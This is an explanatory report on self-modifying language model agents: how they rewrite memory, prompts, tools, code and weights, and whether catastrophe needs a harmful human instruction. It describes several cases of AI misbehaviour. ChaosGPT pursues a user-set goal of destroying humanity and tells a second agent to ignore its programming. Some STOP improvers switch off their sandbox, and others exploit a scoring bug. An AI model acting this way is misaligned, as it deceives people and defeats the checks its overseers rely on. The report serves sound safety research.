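# Self-modifying language model agents and whether their danger depends on human instruction

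## What a self-modifying language model agent is

A self-modifying language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and makes lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, tools or code as it works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Some researchers think these agents could cause a catastrophe only if a person asked for harm. Others think a catastrophe could also come from a harmless task, from aims the model acquired in training, or from error.

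A language model is a program trained on text that replies to text with more text, such as a sentence, computer code or a command. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it replies. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a model retains information from one exchange to the next only if the text it receives includes that information. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and respect limits, also works by changing the weights.

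A language model on its own only returns text. To act, it needs software that runs its commands and shows it the results. This software, called the scaffold or, by many engineers, the harness, includes code, prompts, memory files and tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

### Three turns of the loop

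Suppose an operator, the person or organisation that starts an agent, gives the agent a folder of three invoices and asks it to write their total to a file.

In the first turn, the scaffold assembles one long text. It begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions on the model's role, goals and limits, followed by a description of the available tools and the task. The model replies with a command to print the contents of the folder. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text: three invoices, for 310.00, 1.240,50 and 89.90 euros.

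In the second turn, the model receives the whole text again, with its command and the output added. It replies with a short program that adds up the amounts. The scaffold runs the program, which stops with an error because one supplier writes amounts with a comma before the cents and a point after the thousands. The scaffold adds the error message to the text.

In the third turn, the model replies with a corrected program that treats this invoice separately and writes the total, 1,640.40 euros, to a file. The scaffold runs the program without an error. The model then replies with a closing message instead of a command, which ends the loop.

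The operator supplied a goal, and the model chose the steps. Nobody told the agent to print the folder or explained how to handle the comma. Choosing their own steps makes agents useful, but it also makes the dispute about instructions hard to settle, because even an obedient agent does many things that no one explicitly asked for.

So far the agent has corrected a program that was part of its work, but it has not modified itself. If the operator starts it again next month on a similar folder, it will run into the same error.

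### What an agent can change in itself

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its model, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, to perform better in future. The change must last and must alter how the agent behaves, so temporarily following an instruction does not count. The agent must also have some way to explore or learn on its own initiative. The survey treats full autonomy as an aspiration and includes many systems that still depend on people for part of the process.

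Their notation makes the idea exact. For an agent built on a single model, they write Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), where ψ is the model, C the context (prompt and memory), W the set of tools, and Γ the architecture, or control flow, that connects them. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that takes the agent, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r it received, and returns a changed agent:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

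In the invoice case, τ is the three turns, r includes the error message, and Π′ might differ from Π by a single line in C. The designer looks for the f that maximizes the total of a score U over a series of tasks. U measures performance, such as accuracy or completion time, so a safety limit affects the total only if whoever defines U includes it.

The shallowest change is to notes and memory. After the third turn, the agent might save a note that these invoices put a comma before the cents. Next month the scaffold includes that note in the model's input text, and the model can write a working program on the first attempt. Mem0, one of the memory systems that Gao and colleagues describe, extracts facts from recent dialogue, then adds them to a store, merges them with existing entries, or deletes entries that conflict with them.

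A change to the system prompt goes further, because the prompt sets the agent's role and limits as well as giving it information. An agent with permission to edit it could add a rule to check number formats before any sum, or delete a rule that confines it to the invoice folder. Gao and colleagues point out that such an edit directly alters the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Some methods in their survey generate many candidate prompts and keep the one that scores best on test examples. Another, SPO, uses no human feedback. It has the model produce its own training data for refining the prompt and compare pairs of its own outputs.

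An agent can also add to its tools and skills. It could save its corrected program under a name and call it whenever invoices arrive. New tools extend what an agent can do, and a tool for paying invoices would carry risks that a note about commas does not.

The scaffold's code is a deeper layer still, and includes the loop itself and the rules about which commands need a person's approval. Ren and colleagues explain that the scaffold constructs what the model sees, selects actions and enforces constraints. An agent that can edit all of it can therefore edit the checks on its own conduct. The Self-Improving Coding Agent works at this level, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Self-modifying programs are much older than language models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that self-modification makes programs less predictable and their errors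 harder to find, and that it raises security concerns, so some programmers advise against it where predictability matters.

The deepest change to a scaffold is a change to the procedure that proposes changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step written by people examines past results and the agent's code, then produces an instruction on what to improve next, and the agent cannot edit that step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. They combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, into one program. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code.

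Their reason was that getting better at a task often doesn't make an agent better at improving itself. An agent that becomes better at coding may also become better at rewriting its own code, but one that becomes better at poetry probably will not. The first version of their system was deliberately simple. The meta agent had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and changing files, and it received the location of its own code, earlier evaluation results and the number of attempts remaining. Over time it built itself persistent memory and a way to track performance. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let the system change the model's weights, the evaluation procedure or the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

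Changing the weights is a further step, but in the rest of this report "self-modification" usually means only lasting changes to the scaffold. Gao and colleagues describe one way to change weights, the Self-Challenging Agent, in which a model writes problems for itself, solves them, and trains on the successful solutions. Ren and colleagues treat weight changes as a separate pathway that is slower but more stable, while scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse.

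The division matters for safety because some limits on an agent are in its weights and others are in its scaffold. An agent that rewrites its scaffold does not undo the safety training in its weights, although a new prompt may change how the model behaves. It can directly edit limits that exist only in the system prompt or code, unless the operator keeps them where the agent has no permission to write.

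### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT was the first such agent to attract wide public attention. The developer Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It used the same loop as the invoice example. According to the documentation of the project, now spelled AutoGPT, the model repeatedly chooses what to do while the program feeds the results back into the prompt. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, listed internet access, file storage, and short-term and long-term memory among its features. It also warned that the program was an experiment, might perform poorly in complex business settings and was expensive to run.

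By default, AutoGPT required a user to approve every action, but its continuous mode removed that step. The user guide advises against this mode, warning that the agent may run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise. The guide also advises users to leave on a setting that confines the agent to one folder, unless the agent runs in an isolated environment. The approval step and the folder restriction are part of the scaffold and do not change what the model has learned.

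Early descriptions emphasized self-improvement. The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* quoted Richards's statement of 1 April 2023 that Auto-GPT could now write and run its own code, which would allow it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". However, in the demonstration, as Digital Trends described it, the agent revised a small mathematics library, added tests and corrected a misspelling of "radius". This is the same kind of work as fixing the invoice program, and it left the agent's own scaffold unchanged.

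Within days, an anonymous user had turned Auto-GPT into ChaosGPT. Fox News listed the five goals the user set: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the user also gave the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user switched on continuous mode, and the agent could browse the internet, read and write files, run code and communicate with other agents.

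A video of about 25 minutes showed the run. At each turn the program printed headings for thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism. According to Futurism, its opening plan was to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article on the results, and design ways to use such weapons in its long-term planning. The search led to the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

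The agent then tried to delegate further research to a second agent running on OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching alone, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*. It also wrote that it needed more power before it could obtain such a weapon, and that it should seek that power by legally influencing people on Twitter. When Vice reported on the experiment, the visible result was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

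The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted that agents like ChaosGPT struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes, and that ChaosGPT itself had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that it could not hack computers, or survive and spread. Its self-modification hardly went beyond the shallowest level, since saving files gave it a memory but did not improve its planning.

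Safety training did not stop the main agent, though it may explain why the second one refused. Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. If The Decoder is right that it ran on GPT-3.5, the same model pursued the destruction of humanity under one prompt and declined to help with it under another. That would be an early sign of how much the text given to a model can affect its behavior, although a single video is weak evidence.

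Newer models have long since replaced those of that period. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its service for developers in October 2026, and ChatGPT now runs on GPT-6 Astra. The failure of ChaosGPT, an agent from April 2023, is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could do with the same five goals.

### Four sources of harm

ChaosGPT is the clearest case of harm by instruction, because a person typed in a destructive goal and the agent worked towards it. An agent can receive instructions in a task, a system prompt or a file that it reads.

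Harm can also begin with an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The invoice agent, asked only for a sum, might find that it lacks permission to open one file, come across an administrator's password and use it. The classic example is the paperclip maximiser, which Vice contrasted with ChaosGPT. A machine told to make paperclips uses up all the resources on Earth, and humanity dies as a by-product. ChaosGPT's search for power looks similar, but its user had asked for global dominance, so it is weak evidence about what agents do under harmless instructions.

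An intrinsic goal is an aim that a model acquired in training and that no current instruction supplies. The Center for AI Safety raised a related possibility in the same newsletter, citing research in which language models playing text-based games often behaved in deceptive or power-seeking ways. It suggested that agents trained to achieve goals may learn by default that the end justifies the means. Such behaviour need not amount to an intrinsic goal, since a model that deceives to win a game may simply be pursuing the game's objective. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to remove the objective and see whether the behaviour remains.

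Finally, harm can come from error or drift, without any harmful goal. Suppose the invoice agent carelessly saves its note as "ignore points in amounts". The rule is correct for the invoice that caused the error, but it turns the amounts on the other two from 310.00 and 89.90 euros into 31,000 and 8,990. If the agent stores the rule in a tool and later agents copy the tool, the mistake spreads, even though every instruction was harmless and the only goal was a correct total. Self-modification makes this source of harm more important because errors can persist in what the agent saves.

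These sources can combine. An agent might carelessly edit out a safety rule and then receive a harmful request that the rule would have blocked. Removing either the edit or the request might have prevented the harm.

### Necessary and sufficient

People who debate the role of human instruction often confuse two claims: that catastrophe will happen only if someone gives a harmful instruction (the instruction is necessary), and that catastrophe will follow whenever someone gives one (the instruction is sufficient).

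The claims can be true or false independently. A person may believe that a very capable agent would carry out a destructive order and could also do great damage without one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that more advanced rogue systems could cause mass destruction without an explicit order to harm humanity, which denies necessity. Someone else may accept necessity but reject sufficiency, believing that only a malicious person could set off a catastrophe but that safety training and outside defences will usually defeat the attempt.

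Whether a harmful instruction is enough to cause harm always depends on the agent and its surroundings. In April 2023, ChaosGPT received about as harmful an instruction as anyone could write and ran without human approval, but it only produced two tweets. The instruction was not enough for that agent with those tools, though a more capable agent with weaker limits could give a different result.

ChaosGPT had a harmful instruction from the start, so the case can't show whether an agent needs one to cause a catastrophe. Futurism found the experiment worrying mainly because of the human motives behind it, which is a fair comment on ChaosGPT but doesn't apply to agents whose operators mean well. Answering the question requires evidence from agents with harmless instructions. A single catastrophe under such instructions would disprove the claim that harmful ones are necessary. Smaller incidents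 can only make the claim more or less plausible, depending on whether the same behaviour could cause far greater damage in a more capable agent.

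## How agents rewrite their own code, and how much they gain

The damage an agent could do, whatever its instructions, depends partly on how capable it can make itself. Researchers have studied this by letting agents rewrite their own scaffolds and testing each new version on a fixed set of tasks. Scores have risen, sometimes by tens of percentage points, but the gains depend heavily on the model inside the scaffold and on how simple the starting agent was.

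### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a self-modifying program predates language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its environment, and the rewards and costs of its actions. Its goal is to maximise a utility u, the total reward r it can expect from the present moment until the end of its life at time T:

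u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The proof searcher checks pairs, each containing a program that would rewrite the machine's code and an attempted proof that running the program now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. Once the searcher finds a pair with a valid proof, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

This condition is demanding. If the machine leaves its code alone, the searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available one, given its axioms and its utility. The machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

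The drawback is that the machine must ignore every rewrite it cannot prove would help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and some of these may say that a certain rewrite would help. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it must skip rewrites whose proofs are too long to find.

A language model's response to a new prompt or tool depends on billions of learned numbers, and no one knows how to derive it from axioms, so no one can prove in advance that a change to an agent will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a coding agent but may suit one set-up and confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, like others, have replaced proof with experiment. The agent makes the change, runs the new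 version and looks at its score. This makes self-modification practical but gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early experiment of this kind with a language model was the work of Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their starting point was a program called an improver. It takes a scoring function u, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

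s′ = I(u, s, L)

A good improver returns an s′ that scores much higher than s. The first improver, called the seed improver (I₀), was only a few lines long. It prompted the model for several better versions of s, scored each with u and returned the best.

To compare improvers, Zelikman and colleagues defined a meta-utility û, which is the average score an improver reaches over a set D of tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

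An improver is a piece of text, so it can itself be the solution that needs improving, and û can be the scoring function. This gives the update at the centre of the method, in which each improver produces its own successor:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The following numbers are invented to show one round. Suppose D contains a scheduling problem, whose starting solution scores 0.40, and a packing problem, whose starting solution scores 0.20. The seed improver, I₀, raises these scores to 0.50 and 0.30, so their average, û(I₀), is 0.40. I₀ then receives its own code as the solution to improve and prompts the model for three new versions. Version A raises the two problems' scores to 0.45 and 0.25, an average of 0.35. Version B raises them to 0.60 and 0.40, an average of 0.50. Version C stops with an error and scores 0. I₀ returns version B, which becomes I₁.

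In the next round, I₁ searches for its own replacement. If version B won because it has a better method of searching, it may find a stronger successor than I₀ would have found. But it won by improving a schedule and a packing plan, which is a different task from improving an improver. Zelikman and colleagues relied on the intuition that the two skills tend to go together. The procedure also requires many calls to the model, because scoring each candidate means running it on every task.

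The main test was a problem called learning parity with noise. The program sees strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the seed improver reached an average accuracy of about 61%, and the average on new instances rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement.

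One of the better improvers from this experiment also worked on other problems. After four rounds, Zelikman and colleagues tested it on five new tasks without further changes, and it beat the seed improver on all five, though by very different margins. On 3-SAT, which asks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which assigns facilities to locations at the lowest total cost, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. During self-improvement the model had seen only the improver's code and a general description of the scoring, not the parity task itself, which helps explain why the new search methods carried over.

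Those methods were familiar from computer science. GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and builds on each. It also wrote genetic algorithms, and programs that took bigger risks early in the search and smaller ones later.

Weaker models mostly made their improver programs worse. GPT-3.5 began with a higher accuracy than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, but its average then fell, and only 12% of its 25 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. It often had reasonable ideas but wrote incorrect code for them. Some of its changes, such as replacing random strings in the program, did little damage to a short solution but ruined the improver, which then had to carry out the next round. The open model Mixtral declined more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless edits to prompts and documentation.

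Some of the apparent gains were also false. The code that scored the parity task did not check the shape of the answers, so when one improver returned them in an unexpected shape, the code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%. A few improvers switched off a sandbox meant to confine them. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that their system's scaffolds were better than those of human experts, and they pointed out that the model's weights never changed.

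### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer kept one improver at a time, so a bad change could make every later version worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps every working agent it produces. It began with a deliberately simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations without changing the model's weights.

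Each iteration starts by choosing a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but so are agents that have had few children. If α is an agent's score between 0 and 1, and n is its number of children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Take an invented archive of three agents. One solves 50% of tasks and has no children, which gives it a weight of 0.50. Another also solves 50% but has four children, so its weight is 0.10. The last solves 20%, has no children and gets a weight of about 0.05. Their chances are about 77%, 15% and 7%. The weakest agent still has a chance, because an unpromising design may contain an idea that pays off later.

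A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a new agent.

Before the new agent enters the archive, it attempts 10 programming tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public Python projects, only 51.3% of the new agents kept this ability. Those agents then attempted 50 more tasks, and the strongest attempted another 140.

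The best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final score was 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over to the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score may also be somewhat high, because it comes from tasks that the search used.

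Many of the useful changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view a file by lines and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and use a model to choose the best one. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent.

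Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the original simple agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents changing themselves, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%. Without the archive, each version could build only on the one before it, and the score was 23.0%. Always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent gave 39.7%.

The 39.0% result limits what we can conclude from the experiment about runaway self-improvement. Nearly two thirds of the gain over the starting agent came without any agent getting better at making changes. Self-improvement in the strict sense added the remaining 11 points. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement cost about $10,000.

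The new scaffolds also helped other models, but unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini to do the tasks, the best agent barely helped the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%.

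Zhang and colleagues read these figures as evidence that the improvements generalise. Their reading is convincing for SWE-bench, but the Polyglot result is evidence against it. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a higher score than 80 iterations of rewriting had achieved with o3-mini.

Some of the gains could in principle also have come from agents storing answers, because o1 saw the hidden tests for tasks that an agent had failed during the search. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code by hand and found no sign of this. Stored answers would also be hard to reconcile with the large gains with other models and on other benchmarks. For example, the best SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on Polyglot to 28.9% without having seen a Polyglot task.

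Several later systems vary the same design. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform as well as by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a software problem, rather than in a separate round of self-improvement. Changing tools during a task is closer to how an agent might modify itself in ordinary use.

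### Hyperagents

Hyperagents can edit the step that decides what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that step was fixed and tailored to coding. Zhang and colleagues asked whether being able to edit it would let an agent improve at tasks that have little to do with programming, and whether the agent would also get better at improving itself.

The experiments covered four domains. In coding, the system raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. This was about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although no one had tailored the system to coding. In paper review, the agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, the agent wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking and was then tested on writing a function that made the robot raise its body as high as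 possible. The fourth domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, served mainly to test whether skills from the others carried over.

| Domain | Starting agent | Best agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, full Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 30.7%, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Paper review, accuracy | 0% | 71.0% | 63.0%, reviewer designed by people |
| Robot rewards, score from 0 to 1 | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, standard reward function |
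| Mathematics grading, starting from a strong grader | 56.1% | 60.1% | none |

Paper review shows the largest gain, but part of it came from learning to give answers in the required format. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not do so. The reviewer that people had designed is a fairer baseline, and the difference there is 8 points. In robotics, the best hyperagents found reward functions that made the robot jump, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often found ones that only made it stand tall. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant in either robotics or paper review. Without human tailoring, hyperagents roughly matched what the older system did with it. The older system's median score in paper review was zero without tailoring.

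One of the procedures the agents wrote for themselves was a performance tracker, which recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising. In a note saved to memory, one agent compared two versions and planned to combine them. The first judged papers accurately but rejected too many, while the second was more balanced but slightly less accurate.

To test whether such procedures are useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues took agents from the paper review and robotics runs and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good mathematics grader, keeping the part that makes changes fixed. The transferred agents reached 63.0% accuracy, while the starting agent stayed at zero over the same number of attempts. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave almost the same benefit, 62.0 points, while transferring only the part that does tasks gave 10.0 points. This is good evidence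 that the system had learned something about improving agents in general, although here too the starting agent's zero reflected a failure to follow the answer format.

The advantage shrank when the starting agent had more time and permission to change its whole program. After 200 iterations, agents that began with the transferred skills reached 64.0% and agents that began without them reached 61.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier self-improvement gave the agents a faster start, but the experiment did not show that it led to a higher final score. The last row of the table suggests a similar limit, since the system gained only 4 points on the full benchmark when it began with a grader that experts had already designed well.

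Zhang and colleagues draw the same boundary themselves, and write that the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

The weights stayed the same in all three of these systems. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, September 2026) argues that such a system must eventually stop improving. It compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where better tools let the hands do more but no rearrangement makes them more skilful.

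The mathematics is simple. Suppose an agent's work has a quality V between 0 and 1, and starts at 0.40. All its future gains together can then come to no more than 0.60, so it could gain 0.05 per round for at most 12 rounds. In general, if η_t is the gain in round t and V(z₀) the initial quality, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

and if the agent keeps improving forever, its gains must shrink towards zero. The same holds for any fixed ceiling B below 1. An agent whose gains never fell below some positive amount would sooner or later break through any ceiling, which it could do only if the set of changes within its reach kept growing. A growing set is not enough by itself, since the gains might still shrink.

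Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then write a self-improving system as S = (W, C), with frozen weights W and a scaffold C that the agent can rewrite. They assume that rewriting C can make new changes possible while W stays the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to find corrections that it previously had no way to check. They also assume that the weights set a ceiling, V*(W), that the model can't exceed with any scaffold it could build. It follows that the system levels off at or below V*(W), and that exceeding that ceiling requires changing the model's weights or architecture.

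Adding copies of the agent does not help much either. Choosing the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's maximum performance sooner but does not exceed it. A majority vote can do better than any single agent, as long as fewer than half of the agents fail on each task. In one test with 30 agents from the same model family, there were 23 tasks out of 55 that most of the agents failed.

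The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of a ceiling, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues clearly say they did not prove. The assumption is plausible for a task such as fixing a known bug, where a perfect answer exists. It is harder to defend for open-ended work such as research, where quality may have no maximum. It also fits poorly with an agent that can call a stronger model or train a new one from its scaffold, because some of the agent's ability would then come from outside W.

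Even where a ceiling exists, the argument does not establish how high it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine's new scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score without changing the model's weights. A test using the simple scaffold, before the new one was built, would have badly underestimated the model. For safety, how far an agent is from its ceiling may matter more than whether it has one.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since their agents revised their work and not their scaffolds. They let an agent make up to four attempts at each of 55 software problems. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. With the weaker Claude Haiku, it fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then to 0.033. But problems dropped out once the agent solved them, which left harder ones for later rounds and could explain part of the decline. They also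 examined 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell from one saved change to the next. Human programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools, which suggests that it may be a general feature of editing.

The choice of model had a much clearer effect. Sonnet passed all the tests on 71% to 75% of the problems and Haiku on 29% to 38%, while different kinds of feedback between attempts made no detectable difference. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process while it worked. This approach did better than more conventional methods with a strong model but worse with a medium-strength one. Similarly, GPT-4 succeeded with the Self-Taught Optimizer, while GPT-3.5 failed.

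Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, a direct test that holds the model fixed and changes only the scaffold. It would compare an agent without tools, an agent that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If the share of problems the agent can solve given many attempts stays the same at every step, these scaffolds do not expand the set of problems it can solve. If the share rises while the agent is writing its own tools, a frozen model can become markedly more capable between safety assessments. They point out that the safety policies of leading AI companies mostly schedule new assessments around training, which would miss such a change.

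### Editing the weights directly

The ceiling argument does not apply to an agent that can change its own weights. One way an agent can do this is by arranging its own training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) presented SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data and instructions for the update, and ordinary training then changes the weights. In November 2026, two groups reported models that edited their own weights directly rather than through training.

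At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the roughly 800 million weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model often repeated the same piece of reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra studied the small model's answers to practice problems, traced the fault to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33.1%, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026).

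The edit removed an obstacle and did not teach the model any mathematics. The method did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, because that model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single source that Astra could correct. Astra was also editing other models rather than itself, and Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* noted that they were thousands of times smaller than Astra. The article quoted Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, who thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

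Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities reported a model that edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model was given its 27 billion weights, a pool of 3,000 practice problems with graded answers, and a place to write and run code, but no tools for training. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit and then had to submit the edit or withdraw it.

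In one version of the experiment, the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that the model had not seen. Another gained 4.0 points, and the last gained 0.5, which could have been chance. The model was better at repair. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one layer with random numbers, which left the model able to solve almost nothing. Told only that some values were wrong, the model found the damaged block and replaced its values. It used text problems to do this, but the repaired model also recovered 83% of the original accuracy on tests with images.

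Model size again made the difference, as smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves with random changes. The experiment shows that a model can improve itself a little in this way. Every session started from the original weights, so it did not test whether gains build on each other or whether an improved model would be better at the next edit. Fan and colleagues asked that a person check and approve every new version a model makes of itself. The Rio Times observed that their tests covered accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, but not safety.

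### Agents that help build the next model

A company that uses agents to develop its next model is doing something different from these experiments. The agents write software, run experiments and prepare data rather than altering themselves, and the company then trains a new model with new weights. The new model may do the same work better, which creates a loop similar to the one in the Self-Taught Optimizer, but each round takes far more computing power, and the company decides what to train and when. The argument that gains hit a ceiling does not apply to this loop as a whole, because the weights change with every new model. Zhang and colleagues imagined a Darwin Gödel Machine that rewrites its own training program, but left it for later because training a model was too expensive.

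Agents already do much of the programming. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's main software, according to a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent in February 2025. Engineers increasingly tell the agent what they want and let it choose how to do it. The share of code doesn't measure how much faster the next model arrives, because writing code is only part of the work and people may spend the time they save checking what the agent wrote.

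## The view that the danger comes from what people tell agents to do

A more capable agent can do more damage, but its capability doesn't settle what it will try to do. On one view, people settle that, and an agent will cause a catastrophe only if someone tells it to do something catastrophic. The strongest argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language agent's goals are text that people supply.
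2. The model reads this text in its ordinary sense, which includes the limits that any sensible reader would take for granted.
3. Therefore, an agent has a catastrophic goal only if someone has supplied one.

The conclusion that catastrophe requires a harmful instruction also depends on the assumption that agents won't cause a catastrophe by mistake. The argument matters even without this assumption, because it would rule out an agent that turns against people on its own initiative.

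### Goals in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, supports both premises. They set malicious users aside and asked how likely people are to lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They argued that people would be much less likely to lose control of an AGI if it were built as a language agent.

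They compared language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a mathematical reward function and training adjusts the agent to score well on it. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys for their own sake.

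An operator can tell a language agent in English to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and can write limits such as "Do not harm humans" next to the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected such an agent to understand that flipping a brick isn't stacking it, and that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. Because the agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, a person or a less capable AI could read them and stop a dangerous plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that none of this requires the agent to have real beliefs or desires, as long as it behaves as if it did.

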